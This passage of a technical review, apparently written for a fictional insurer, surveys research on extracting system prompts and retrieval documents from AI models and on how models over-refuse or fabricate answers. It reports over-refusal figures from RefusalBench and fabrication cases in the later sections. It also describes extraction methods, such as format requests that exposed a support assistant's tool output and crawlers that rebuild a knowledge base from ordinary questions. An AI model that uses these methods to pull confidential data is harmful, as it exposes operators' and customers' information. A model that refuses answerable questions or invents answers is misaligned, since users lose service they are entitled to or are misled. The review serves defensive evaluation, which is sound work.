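Here *A* is the average attention per token in the model's last layer. They combined 10 system prompts, 200 attack queries and 100 protective instructions into 200,000 cases for each of three open models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). The instruction's share tended to be lower when an attack succeeded, and the difference was already present at the first token of the reply. This fits the role-play experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, who found that the model's state just before its first word affected whether it refused.

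Yang and colleagues also found that the lead of the attacker's tokens grew at each stage of the calculation: it was almost absent in the model's internal states, slight in the key vectors, clear in the scores, and largest after softmax.

The published averages imply a smaller effect than this account suggests, however. In Llama-3.1-8B, 3.583% of the attacker's tokens scored zero or above, compared with 3.314% of the instruction's tokens, and these scores averaged 0.727 and 0.631. The researchers derive an approximate formula for the ratio of the two texts' attention. For texts of equal length, it gives:

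*e*^(0.727 − 0.631) × (3.583 / 3.314) ≈ 1.19

So the attacker's message would get about 19% more attention than the instruction. The same calculation gives 64% more for Mistral-7B. Both differences are much smaller than in the researchers' example of a successful attack, where the instruction got almost no attention. A few tokens with very high scores could explain this discrepancy, since an average would hide them.

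Cause and effect are also hard to separate. If an instruction supplies the words of a refusal, a model that refuses will attend to the instruction because it is copying from it. A model that complies doesn't need those words, so the low share of attention on the instruction would be a result of the failed refusal rather than its cause. A better test is to change the attention directly and count the leaks, and the researchers' own defence comes close to doing this.

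### Defences and what they cost

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called LeakBench to compare defences fairly. It has 50 system prompts from public collections, 200 attack queries for each of the three models, and about 5,000 ordinary questions that suit the applications. GPT-4.1 scored each reply to an attack from 1 to 10 for how much of the prompt it revealed. It also scored replies to ordinary questions for usefulness and for consistency with the undefended application's replies.

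The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, on which every defence ran.

| Defence | How it works | Leak score (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) | Consistency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Forbids disclosure | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| Random insertion | Puts irrelevant tokens around the prompt | 6.02 | 7.13 | 6.88 |
| Repeated prefix | Puts long, repetitive text before the prompt | 5.63 | 7.42 | 7.03 |
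| Fake prompt | Adds a decoy that is easy to extract | 6.20 | 7.21 | 6.59 |
| Local lookup | Limits how much text a reply may quote | 7.09 | 7.59 | 6.66 |
| PromptKeeper | Checks replies for leaks and rewrites suspicious ones | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation | Replaces the prompt with learned numbers | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | Replaces the prompt with learned numbers inside the model | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
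| AREA | Keeps the prompt and adds learned numbers after the instruction | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

Added text keeps the application useful but leaves a lot of leakage. PromptKeeper, the output detector, measures how probable a reply is and flags it if that probability is unusual for the application. It had lower leak scores on the other two models (2.58 and 2.53), but usefulness fell to 3.99 and 4.45. The researchers attribute this drop to good answers to open-ended questions varying so much that many of them look unusual.

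PromptObfuscation and SysVec leak very little because they remove the prompt's text. PromptObfuscation directly learns the numbers that would represent the words in the model, which produces a "soft prompt" that nobody can read. SysVec does something similar deeper inside the model. Both methods have to reproduce the written prompt's effect by training on a limited set of examples, which can't cover every rule. An insurer's prompt with many exceptions would probably lose more of its effect than a prompt that only sets a tone.

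AREA, short for Attention Re-Anchoring, is the researchers' own method. It leaves the written prompt unchanged and adds a soft prompt of eight tokens immediately after the protective instruction. Training adjusts only these tokens. It aims to make the model attend more to the instruction than to the user's message at the start of a reply, answer attacks with a fixed refusal, and keep its answers to ordinary questions close to what they were before. Training used 200 ordinary questions and 20 attack queries, and took about nine minutes per system prompt on a single high-end processor, compared with 12 to 39 minutes for the two replacement methods.

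This design provides some of the missing evidence for attention drift. When the researchers dropped the attention aim, leakage increased, so attention to the instruction seems to matter. Leakage increased slightly more when they dropped the training on refusals, so attention alone doesn't explain AREA's success.

The researchers also tested AREA on an agent that uses a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to search a knowledge base. With AREA, the agent worked about as well as it did without a defence and leaked much less. PromptObfuscation made the same agent unreliable at calling its search, which would be a serious fault in an assistant like Larkfield's.

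AREA held up against most attacks designed to defeat it. In the hardest test, another model repeatedly rewrote the attack, and the researchers picked the best attempts by comparing the replies with the real prompt, which a real attacker couldn't do. After about 450 queries, the similarity between reply and prompt had risen to about 0.67, mostly because the replies paraphrased the prompt.

For Larkfield, access is a more immediate problem than attackers of this kind. Training AREA requires access to the model's internals, so it suits a platform that hosts the model but not an insurer that rents one through an ordinary interface. Each system prompt also needs its own soft prompt. The usability results also leave a gap, because the ordinary questions were about each application's task. A customer who asks what the assistant can help with, or why it won't discuss her neighbour's claim, comes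 closer to asking about its instructions. A defence trained to give a fixed refusal to requests for those instructions might refuse her questions too, so a test suite needs questions like hers as controls.

### Watching the questions

A filter can also check user messages for extraction attempts, but general detectors for prompt injection don't transfer well to this task. Yang and colleagues ran one, DataSentinel, on the LeakBench attacks, and it caught 38.3%. They think it missed the rest because many of the messages only ask for text and don't try to give the model a new task.

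Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard, a detector specifically for extraction. It first scores each message by itself and blocks the obvious attempts. It then links each message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough, so repeated rewordings of the same request form a large cluster. A statistical test picks out unusually large clusters, and a small neural network classifies their shape as resembling either an attack or honest work, such as repeated edits to a letter.

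When one message in ten was an attack, AdvGuard caught 91.1% to 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary messages. PromptGuard, an existing detector, caught only about 35% of the messages from LeakAgent, an automated attacker that learns which wordings work. In a further test, AdvGuard screened messages from two automated attackers to four models. The attackers recovered the exact system prompt in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence and in 1% or less with AdvGuard. The four models were all small or old, and one was GPT-2, from 2019.

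The session analysis starts only once a cluster has at least 30 messages, so it can't stop an attacker who succeeds before then. Zheng and colleagues report that 33 of their 41 models complied with a single direct request. Only AdvGuard's first stage could catch such a request. Nayan and colleagues also exclude attackers who spread their messages over several accounts.

False alarms would be a bigger problem at Larkfield than in the tests, because far fewer than one customer in ten is an attacker. If 10 of every 10,000 messages were extraction attempts, a false-positive rate of 3.4% would produce about 340 false alarms, and even a rate of 0.5% would produce 50. Once AdvGuard flags a cluster, it blocks the rest of the session, which could cut off a customer whose kitchen is flooding. Larkfield might do better to pass flagged customers to a person.

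PromptKeeper looks much better in this study than on LeakBench. It matched or beat AdvGuard on most measures of leakage. But the two teams used different models and attacks, and Nayan and colleagues did not measure how much each defence harmed ordinary answers. Such harm was PromptKeeper's main weakness on two of the three models in LeakBench.

### Whether the system prompt should be a secret

Many developers regard the system prompt as their property. Yang and colleagues agree, and compare the prompt to the program logic of ordinary software. They contacted 368 developers directly, and many of those who replied were surprised that users could access text the developers had assumed was private. Some then removed personal details or cancelled exposed keys.

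Others do not think the system prompt needs protecting. xAI published Grok's, which removes any reason to extract it. OWASP advises developers to keep passwords and access control out of the system prompt, and says the prompt itself "should not be considered a secret". It gives the example of a bank whose chatbot has a daily transaction limit of $5,000 in its prompt. If the limit exists only in the prompt, an attacker may be able to get the chatbot to ignore it, even without reading it first. If the bank's payment system enforces the limit, knowing the number helps the attacker little.

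Vendors also disagree about whether a leaked system prompt is a vulnerability. All six platforms in the 1,200-application study acknowledged the researchers' reports. Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid bounties, while the other four assigned no severity. OpenAI's public policy is that model safety issues don't suit a bug bounty programme because they aren't separate bugs that can be fixed directly. Microsoft states in its severity classification for AI systems that extracting a service's system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability", but it rates extracting another user's confidential input as "Important", its second-highest level. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers up to $30,000 for a serious flaw but lists attempts to leak the system prompt among the reports that typically earn nothing.

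OWASP has the better argument on security. An operator can't rely on a secret that four in five applications reveal, and following OWASP's advice removes most of the harm. But a leak can still do harm. In one of OWASP's own scenarios, an attacker reads the system prompt and uses its contents to get past the rules. Yang and colleagues cite a real flaw in Windsurf, a coding agent, where an attacker could use leaked instructions to misuse a tool for reading web pages and send out private configuration files.

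OWASP's advice also doesn't cover copying. For an application in the GPT Store, the system prompt may be most of the product, so a competitor who obtains it can copy the product without breaking into anything. Larkfield doesn't face the same risk, because nobody can set up an insurer from a chatbot's instructions. Its testers should still include the system prompt as a target, but they should judge a leak by what it contains. A leaked instruction to be cheerful is harmless, but an attacker who sees an exception for claims handlers learns what to try next.

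An assistant's success in keeping its system prompt secret is also weak evidence that the rest of its input is safe. The security firm Quarkslab described a case in which an assistant didn't reveal its system prompt but leaked other content.

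## Requests that draw out the underlying documents

A document leaks only if the search returns it and the model repeats its contents. The system prompt is already in the input, so only the second condition applies to it.

### Two conditions for a leak

One long reply can reveal a whole system prompt, but assistants reveal documents a few passages at a time, and the attacker has to guess which questions will retrieve passages she hasn't seen. Researchers therefore measure a document leak by how much the assistant has revealed over many replies.

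A leak rate may be low because the model declined to repeat the retrieved passages or because the questions kept retrieving the same ones. In the second case, questions that retrieved a wider range of passages would produce a higher leak rate with the same model.

### The first measurements

In early 2024, Qi, Zhang and colleagues tested 25 customised versions of ChatGPT whose makers had uploaded files for them to search (*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*). The simplest requests got a refusal or nothing, so the researchers wrote a more elaborate one. All 25 assistants then revealed text from their files, 17 after one message and the other eight after two. Each message yielded about 750 words.

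The researchers also tried to rebuild whole collections. With 100 questions, they recovered 41.7% of a 77,000-word novel (about 32,000 words) and 3.2% of a 1,569,000-word set of Wikipedia articles (about 50,000 words). Some of the novel's text may have come from the model's training rather than the file.

Telling the model not to repeat its documents barely helped, lowering the share of text recovered from a system built on Llama 3 8B from 88.9% to 87.6%. The models tested are long out of date, but later studies still divide an attack into the same two parts: a question that steers the search and a command that gets the model to copy the retrieved text.

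### Coverage and repetition

In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the two parts separately. They ran six published attacks on assistants built with six main models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The collections held scientific abstracts, medical texts, financial questions and emails from the energy company Enron. Each attack used 200 questions, and the search passed up to five passages to the model for each question.

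The researchers calculated three scores:

- coverage = different passages retrieved / (passages per question × questions)
- repetition = replies that repeat at least one passage / questions
- leakage = different passages repeated / (passages per question × questions)

A reply repeats a passage if it reproduces more than half of the passage's words in the same order, with gaps allowed. If coverage and repetition are independent, leakage should be close to their product. The table shows two of the attacks on the Enron emails. The keyword attack builds new questions from terms in earlier replies, and the continuation attack uses questions about text that might come before or after what has already been obtained.

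| Model | Attack | Coverage | Repetition | Product | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Keyword | 88.4% | 100% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Continuation | 69.4% | 61.0% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Keyword | 85.7% | 99.0% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | Continuation | 57.6% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Keyword | 75.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Continuation | 74.8% | 97.3% | 72.8% | 64.4% |

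GPT-5.1 looks safe against the continuation attack and DeepSeek-V3 looks safe against the keyword attack, but each model leaked most of what it could under the other attack. Coverage was fairly high in all six rows, but whether the model obeyed the command to copy varied, and each attack used a different command. A model's result on one attack is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to another.

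To check that the two parts are separate, Zhang and colleagues combined every attack's questions with every attack's command on Qwen3-8B and the scientific collection. With the keyword attack's questions, coverage stayed between 62% and 64% whatever the command, while leakage ranged from 29.8% to 63.2%. Another attack kept retrieving the same passages, so its coverage was about 7%, and it leaked less than 8% even when the model repeated passages in every reply.

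The product of coverage and repetition is a less reliable guide to leakage in other conditions. In a further experiment with questions from a public search benchmark, o4-mini had 82.8% coverage and 20.0% repetition on the scientific collection. Multiplying these gives 16.6%, but measured leakage was only 4.3%, probably because a reply counts towards repetition even if it copies just one of its five passages.

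These percentages are shares of the maximum an attack could obtain, not of the whole collection. An attack with 200 questions could obtain at most 1,000 passages, so 88.3% of the Enron maximum is about 880 of 577,401 emails, or 0.15%. On the much smaller medical collection, the same attack on Gemini 3 Flash leaked 50.1% of the maximum, or about 14% of all the documents. An insurer's staff procedures would probably be an even smaller collection.

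The scores also measure bulk copying. A reply that gave only Larkfield's no-inspection threshold would reproduce far less than half of the paragraph containing it, so it would not count as a leak.

### Which design choices matter

The model's ability to follow instructions seems to matter most. In *LeakDojo*, models that scored higher on a standard test of instruction-following tended to repeat passages more often (correlation 0.58). In the 2024 study, training models to follow instructions also greatly increased copying. Operators want a model that does what it is asked, so they can't easily avoid this risk by choosing one that follows instructions less well.

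Adding a rewriter, which turns each question into several versions to improve the search, raised average coverage and made even badly written attack questions retrieve well. Adding a reranker, which reorders the results, made almost no difference.

A summariser, which cuts each passage down to the parts relevant to the question, usually reduced leakage. With Gemma 3 27B, it lowered leakage from 39.2% to 8.5% on the financial collection and from 20.2% to 0.9% on the scientific one. But the answers became less faithful to the documents, and faithfulness scores fell from 89.6 to 78.5 and from 86.4 to 41.4, respectively. On the medical collection, leakage rose slightly for two of the six models.

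*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks and four defences on medical conversations, Enron emails, a novel series and an encyclopedia. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small open models, all from 2024, so the results are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating current extraction rates. Like *LeakDojo*, the benchmark scores retrieval and repetition separately, and it measures repetition by shared wording and by similarity of meaning.

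Success also depended on how the request framed the copying. Detailed, multi-step instructions succeeded most often, followed by role-play and then plain requests to repeat. Openly telling the model to ignore its instructions succeeded least often, apparently because it triggered the model's safety training.

The two studies disagree about one attack, which computes its questions from the numbers a search engine uses to compare texts. It had the best retrieval score in the benchmark, at 60.9%, but its coverage in *LeakDojo* was usually below 18%. An embedding model produces those numbers, and Qi, Sahu and colleagues found that the attack works well only if the attacker uses the same model as the target. An outsider using Larkfield's chat wouldn't normally know which model that is. Attacks written in natural language didn't have this weakness.

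A stricter search can reduce retrieval by dropping passages that aren't similar enough to the question. In the benchmark, a similarity cut-off of 0.3 weakened the computed and random questions more than the natural ones. A cut-off of 0.5 or more blocked nearly all retrieval, including many passages that honest users needed.

### The Quarkslab case

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes an attack that, unlike those above, didn't tell the model to copy its documents. The security firm Quarkslab had been hired to attack a customer-support assistant before its release, and made more than 200 attempts.

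The first 129 attempts failed. All of them asked the assistant to reveal something about itself, whether openly, through a role, inside a legitimate question, or with forged output from its tools. The team then tried requests that set a format for the reply and didn't ask about the assistant. The first of these also failed, but the second, attempt 131, returned something.

More requests of this kind exposed internal procedures for support staff, the assistant's tools and the data passed to them, and the output of its safety classifier. A small script then collected the knowledge base one subject at a time. The assistant never revealed its system prompt.

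The refusals and leaks happened on the pre-production version of the customer's real system. To protect confidentiality, the post shows exchanges from a laboratory copy that Quarkslab built around a fictional health insurer. The copy has four invented procedures and runs on GPT-4.1 mini, because the team didn't know which model the customer used. It sends the model's output to the user unchecked. El Yadini notes that the copy is simpler than the real system and demonstrates the mechanism, not its success rate.

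A model answering in prose picks out what the user needs, but when it has to return raw data, it may reproduce whole records, including parts meant only for the application. A rule against discussing the assistant doesn't clearly cover such a request, because it can be about an ordinary claim. In one laboratory example, a question about a claim gets a normal prose answer, and the same question gets the tool's raw output when the user asks for that format. The comparison is well matched, but it is a single exchange.

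The 129 refusals were weaker evidence than they looked because the team changed the pretext but always asked about the same kind of thing, so they repeatedly tested one part of the assistant's behaviour. Larkfield's testers should also combine format requests with everyday questions about claims, and check the entire reply, including any fields the website wouldn't display.

### When every question is ordinary

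An attacker may not need any pretext. Suppose a competitor asks Larkfield's assistant what happens after a claim for a burst pipe, then a broken window, then a stolen bicycle. A customer might need any of these answers, and the assistant would be wrong to refuse them. But if the answers draw on the staff procedures, a few hundred of them may together reveal most of the claims manual.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, automated this approach in a system called RAGCrawler. It records the facts in earlier answers and how they are connected, looks for gaps, and writes natural questions to fill them. It is given only the general topic of the collection, and its questions never include instructions to copy anything. On four collections and four models, it reached an average of 66.8% of the documents within 1,000 questions, and 84.4% in the best case. That was about 45% more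 than the strongest earlier attack.

These figures count every document the search retrieved, even if the answer used only one sentence from it. The attacker therefore had less than 66.8% of the text. To test whether the answers were still useful, the researchers used them to build a rival assistant. Its replies scored up to 0.699 for similarity to the original assistant's, so the attacker had obtained much more than scattered facts, though not a perfect copy.

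The benchmark by Qi, Sahu and colleagues includes an attack of this type that a word-matching test would miss. On a Vietnamese medical collection, 24.2% of the passages it retrieved were new, compared with 7.5% for an attack using random text. But its answers scored only 2.0 out of 100 for wording shared with the passages, while the random-text attack scored 100 because it told the model to copy them. A filter for malicious questions also let the ordinary ones through.

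A refusal test checks one reply at a time, so it can't show that the documents are safe from this kind of attack. Every reply could be correct, and the replies together could still reveal what the documents say. To detect this, a tester would have to collect the answers to a long series of questions and compare their meaning with that of the confidential documents.

Some extraction is harmless. Larkfield publishes its policy wordings, so it loses nothing if someone reconstructs them from answers. It first has to decide which documents are confidential and which customers may see each one.

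### Filtering by permission

Running the search with the user's permissions is still the most dependable remedy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a claims officer who is allowed to see the claim in her own queue but not the next one, and compares three ways a search system can enforce this limit.

| Method | How it works | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
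| Metadata filtering | Each passage has a label for who may see it, and the search skips the others | Most search databases support it | A new policy may require relabelling every passage, and complex rules are hard to express |
| Separate collections | Each class of document has its own index | A search can't cross from one class to another | Documents get duplicated, and the number of indexes grows quickly |
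| Filtering after the search | Software removes forbidden passages before the model receives them | It is the easiest to build | If the filter fails, nothing else keeps the passage from the model |

The book recommends using labels, with a filter after the search as a backup, and keeping the most sensitive material in separate collections. It advises against relying on the filter alone.

Permission filtering works against role-play, format requests and ordinary questions, but it depends on the verified login that exposes impersonators. Documents must also be labeled correctly, since a staff page marked as public is open to everyone.

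Experiments support leaving the permission decision to ordinary code. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), language models had to apply role permissions themselves when answering questions about databases. The models that leaked less also tended to refuse requests they should have answered. *ARBITER* (2025) added AI filters to conventional role permissions and reached 85% accuracy on artificial test data. That is about one wrong decision in seven, which is too many for customer records, and the paper describes the system as not yet ready to deploy.

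Permission filters leave two problems at Larkfield. One is that the assistant needs the staff procedures to help customers. Larkfield could store a customer version without the threshold, but would then have to keep two versions up to date. Software could also remove the threshold before the passage reaches the model, a method that *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes for personal data and trade secrets. The software would have to recognise every sentence that reveals the threshold, including examples that don't mention a rule.

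The other problem is that a model can combine permitted information to infer something the user shouldn't learn (*Permit*, 2026). If the customer guide describes several claims that Larkfield paid without a visit and several that needed one, the assistant could estimate the threshold from the amounts. Larkfield would have to review the examples together to notice this.

### Checking questions and replies

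An input check looks for requests to extract documents, and an output check compares the reply with the passages. Both can work well until an attacker adapts. Zhang and colleagues tested them with DeepSeek-V3 and the financial collection. One attack leaked 57.5% with no defence and 0.2% once GPT-4.1 mini screened the questions. The researchers then disguised the command as a routine text-handling task, and leakage rose to 59.6%. An output check reduced that to 26.5%.

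The output check blocked a reply if its wording was too similar to the retrieved text. Extra text lowered the similarity score, so a reply could copy a passage and still pass if it added enough other material. For this reason, the researchers measured leaks with a score that ignored extra text. The output check could therefore miss leaks that the researchers' score counted, which may explain some of the remaining leakage.

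A stricter word filter can stop copying, but it protects an author's wording much better than a company's secrets. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test system that blocked replies containing any run of eight words from the documents. Copying of long passages fell to 0.0%, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous replies, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from an assistant running Qwen3-8B.

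Liu and colleagues also reviewed 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems. Only 21 mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or could be reconstructed, so a defence described as effective may never have been tested for this. One input check in the review blocked English extraction requests but allowed 7.5% leakage in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

Output checks can also block answers that honest users need. An insurer's assistant should often quote the exact words of a policy clause, and a general copying filter would prevent that. Larkfield could apply the filter only to confidential passages. It could also search replies for the threshold, but if the threshold is £1,000, this search would block a reply telling a customer that their excess is £1,000. The search would also miss a plain "no" to someone who asks whether a £900 claim needs an inspection.

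El Yadini argues that filtering the output is the only fix that works against format requests. This makes sense for tool data and classifier results. The application produces both, and code can often recognise them by their structure. For staff procedures, a permission filter would act sooner and wouldn't depend on recognising the text.

### Limiting the number of questions

Attacking a whole collection takes many questions. *SNAPRAG* (2026) treats the number of questions as one of the attacker's main constraints and describes an extraction method designed to use fewer. In a longer run of the keyword attack in *LeakDojo*, coverage reached 30.4% of the collection after 500 questions, 47.0% after 1,000 and 83.7% after 6,000. The last 1,000 questions added only 1.5 percentage points.

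If Larkfield allowed each account 30 questions a day, an attacker with one account would need 34 days to ask 1,000. Few customers would reach that limit, although someone with a complicated claim might. The delay would also give Larkfield time to notice an account that asks about every kind of claim without making one.

An attacker can get around the limit by opening more accounts, but this is harder if each account needs a policy number. A limit does almost nothing to protect a single valuable fact, such as the threshold. An attacker may learn it with one question, or with about ten by using imaginary claims to narrow it down.

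### Encryption

Encryption protects documents from someone who gets into the storage. A search system stores each passage both as text and as a list of numbers, from which an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the words. Liu and colleagues cite a method that encrypts the numbers but keeps them searchable, which cut the reconstruction score from 83 to 12. They also point out that this encryption doesn't stop a model from quoting retrieved passages to a user.

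*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) describes a system that encrypts each user's private documents and their embeddings before storing them. When the user signs in and asks a question, the system decrypts them, adds the public documents, and runs an ordinary search. The model then receives readable text, which it needs to answer, so the encryption no longer protects that text.

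The mathematical proof assumes an attacker who can read the stored data but not the keys or the computer's working memory. It doesn't cover a signed-in customer who persuades the model to repeat a passage. The permission check limits anyone who fails the login to searching the public documents, and it would work without encryption.

Encryption also takes time. One version of the design chains the documents so that decrypting each one supplies the key to the next, which makes tampering easier to detect. The other encrypts them separately and is faster. Either would help Larkfield if someone stole a copy of its database, but the threshold would still be in plain text whenever the search passed that staff procedure to the model.

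## Fabricated answers when the documents hold none

Even when permission filters keep Larkfield's no-inspection threshold out of the model's input, a customer can still ask for it. The assistant then has passages about inspections that don't give the figure, and it may make one up. An invented threshold isn't a leak, but a customer who relies on it can lose money. The same thing can happen with any question that the documents don't answer.

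### How an invented answer arises

Fabrication often starts when a search finds related passages but no answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests small models with such passages. This is a harder test than an empty result because the passages supply the right vocabulary and kinds of numbers, so the model only has to invent the rest.

In one example from *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B about the Sulfur Cube, a creature in the video game Minecraft that was missing from the model's documents. The model correctly abstained after one search. When it searched again, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

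Models also tend to answer rather than abstain. Many benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point and never lose one. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) takes up an argument by Kalai and colleagues that developers who train and select models by such scores end up with models that guess. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) A pretext adds to this tendency by giving the model a reason why abstaining would be unkind or useless.

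Suppose a customer comes home after 34 days in hospital and finds a burst pipe. Her policy stops covering burst pipes once the house has been empty for 30 days. She tells the assistant that a plumber is at the door and will leave in ten minutes unless she can promise payment, and asks it to confirm that Larkfield makes an exception for hospital stays.

The search returns the 30-day clause, a page on emergency repairs, and advice on preparing a house for a long holiday. None mentions hospitals. The model may have seen hospital exceptions in other insurers' policies during training, so a "yes" would sound plausible. The repairs page has a sentence about paying plumbers, which the model could apply to the wrong situation. And with ten minutes left, "I can't confirm that" looks like abandoning her in a flooded house.

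If the assistant says yes, she may end up paying the plumber herself. "No, Larkfield makes no exceptions" would also be a fabrication, since that isn't in the documents either, and it might stop her from making a claim that a handler would have allowed. A good reply gives the emergency claims number first, then explains that the documents set a 30-day limit and don't mention hospital stays.

Each experiment below tests only part of this case, in which the text passages lack the answer and an attacker uses a pretext to demand one.

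### RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, October 2025; EACL 2026) is the most detailed test of how the documents affect abstention, which the paper calls "selective refusal". The researchers took 100 questions with a single source document and 100 with several, all of which leading models could answer. They then had language models alter the question or the passages to introduce one of six kinds of defect.

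| Defect | What is wrong | An example at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The text has more than one plausible reading | A page describes two payment limits, then says that "the limit" is £2,000 |
| Contradiction | The passages disagree | One page allows 30 days to report a leak and another allows 60 |
| Missing information | A necessary fact is absent | The guide mentions a limit on emergency repairs but not the amount |
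| False premise | The question assumes something that the passages contradict | She asks for the address of the Leeds branch, and Larkfield has no branches |
| Granularity mismatch | The passages have the wrong level of detail | She asks for the average payout in her town, and the passages describe two claims |
| Epistemic mismatch | The question asks for an opinion or prediction, and the passages hold only facts | She asks which of two policies is nicer to have |

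Each kind of defect comes in three intensities, with about ten ways of making the change at each intensity and 176 in total. At low intensity, the text is slightly untidy, but a competent model can still work out the answer and should give it. In the contradiction above, the low-intensity version might label the 60-day page as last year's edition. At medium intensity, the defect clearly rules out an answer, and at high intensity it is severe, often a logical paradox.

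The low-intensity cases catch models that decline whenever anything looks odd, which matters because real documents are full of small flaws.

Several models wrote the altered versions, then all of them checked each version against seven criteria. Muhamed and colleagues kept a version only if every model approved it. This strictness was justified because, on the single-document set, models passed 91.0% of their own versions but only 82.1% of other models' versions. An expert later reviewed 180 items from each set and approved 93.1% of the single-document items and 88.3% of the multi-document items. Roughly one multi-document item in nine may therefore be faulty, which makes even a perfect model's score somewhat doubtful. The finished single-document and multi-document sets have 1,600 and 1,506 items, respectively.

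Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models. Their main measure, refusal accuracy, counts a refusal as correct only if the model also names the right defect. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest on single documents, at 73.0%. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 47.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet dropped to 36.1%.

Declining for the wrong reason also counts as a failure, so these figures don't mean that DeepSeek-R1 made up an answer more than half the time. Models often reported missing information when the real problem was different, such as an ambiguous question or two pages that contradict each other. That is a much smaller mistake than fabrication, but it can mislead the customer. The assistant should respond to an ambiguous question by asking which limit she means, while a contradiction remains until somebody at Larkfield fixes one of the pages.

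On single documents, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also declined more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. It named the right defect only 54.1% of the time. Muhamed and colleagues had started from questions that all the leading models answered correctly, so a slight alteration was apparently enough to make GPT-4o refuse. Other models that missed fewer refusals also tended to refuse more answerable questions (correlation −0.78).

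The RefusalBench prompt probably influenced both kinds of error. Its instructions were to answer or to issue a specific refusal code, which makes declining look like a normal part of the job. An urgent request, such as one from a customer with a plumber at the door, makes declining look out of place. When Thakur and colleagues used the RefusalBench prompt with their own questions, models declined many they could have answered.

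### Results from 2026

All the models in RefusalBench date from 2025 or earlier. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) reports newer results, but its models also date from 2025. The researchers built 983 test cases from 491 real questions in Chinese company logs, covering fields such as medicine, law and energy. In 227 of these cases, the documents are on topic but don't contain enough information to answer the question. Only 12 of those gaps occurred naturally, and the researchers created the rest.

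The best of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, declined in 42.7% of these cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined in 33.6%, GPT-4.1 in 10.1% and Qwen3-30B-Instruct in 6.6%. These results are worse than the single-document results in RefusalBench, even though the models here didn't have to name the defect. Each question also came with about eight instructions on the assistant's role, the format of the answer and the use of evidence, which may have made the models less likely to check whether an answer existed. Miao and colleagues didn't run the same questions without these instructions, so this is a guess.

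Some cases included rules for handling flawed evidence, such as reporting gaps, and others didn't. The rules improved the recognition of contradictions in all 13 models, but made a statistically significant difference to declining in only two. Miao and colleagues suggest that this is because a contradiction is present in the text, while a gap requires the model to judge that something is absent. The cases with and without rules used different questions, so some of the difference could come from the questions. Larkfield's system prompt already has a rule to admit when the passages contain no answer, but on this evidence it may do little.

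Finished products vary even more. Do Rosario and colleagues gave three commercial systems the same 1,000 documents and 1,000 factual questions, including 18 that the documents didn't answer, and asked each question three times. Google's system, running Gemini 3 Flash, answered those 18 questions 98.1% of the time. OpenAI's, running GPT-5.4, did so 22.2% of the time, and CustomGPT.ai's, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, 16.7%. All three were right on about 97% to 98% of the questions they answered, so an ordinary accuracy score would not have shown this difference.

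The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product they tested. Eighteen questions are too few to separate that product from OpenAI's, but the gap between those two and Google's is too large to be explained by chance. Of the 53 answers that Google's system should not have given, 33 were factually correct, because the model's training had covered those facts. Training is unlikely to have covered whether Larkfield makes an exception for hospital stays, so far fewer of these answers would be correct at an insurer.

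DeclineCraft, from October 2026, tests 27 models on facts too new to be in the documents or known to the model. The questions are about Minecraft features that the game's wiki described only after March 2025, and the documents are the wiki as it stood before then. There are 300 of these questions, plus 700 whose answers are in the documents. The table shows averages over 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

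| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Denied that the thing exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Models said they didn't know much more often when they were given retrieved passages. *MuninAI* (2026), a framework for research groups, also reports this effect. With five retrieved abstracts, Qwen3.6 declined 74.9% of questions, compared with 22.6% without any, and Qwen3.8 declined 49.8%, compared with 4.0%. *MuninAI* treats this as a fault because the models could sometimes answer correctly from memory, but it would be the right behaviour for an insurer.

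Letting a model search again undid part of the gain and added almost nothing to its accuracy. An operator might well allow another search when a customer insists the answer must be somewhere, but each extra round gives the model another chance to find a misleading result, such as a Magma Cube.

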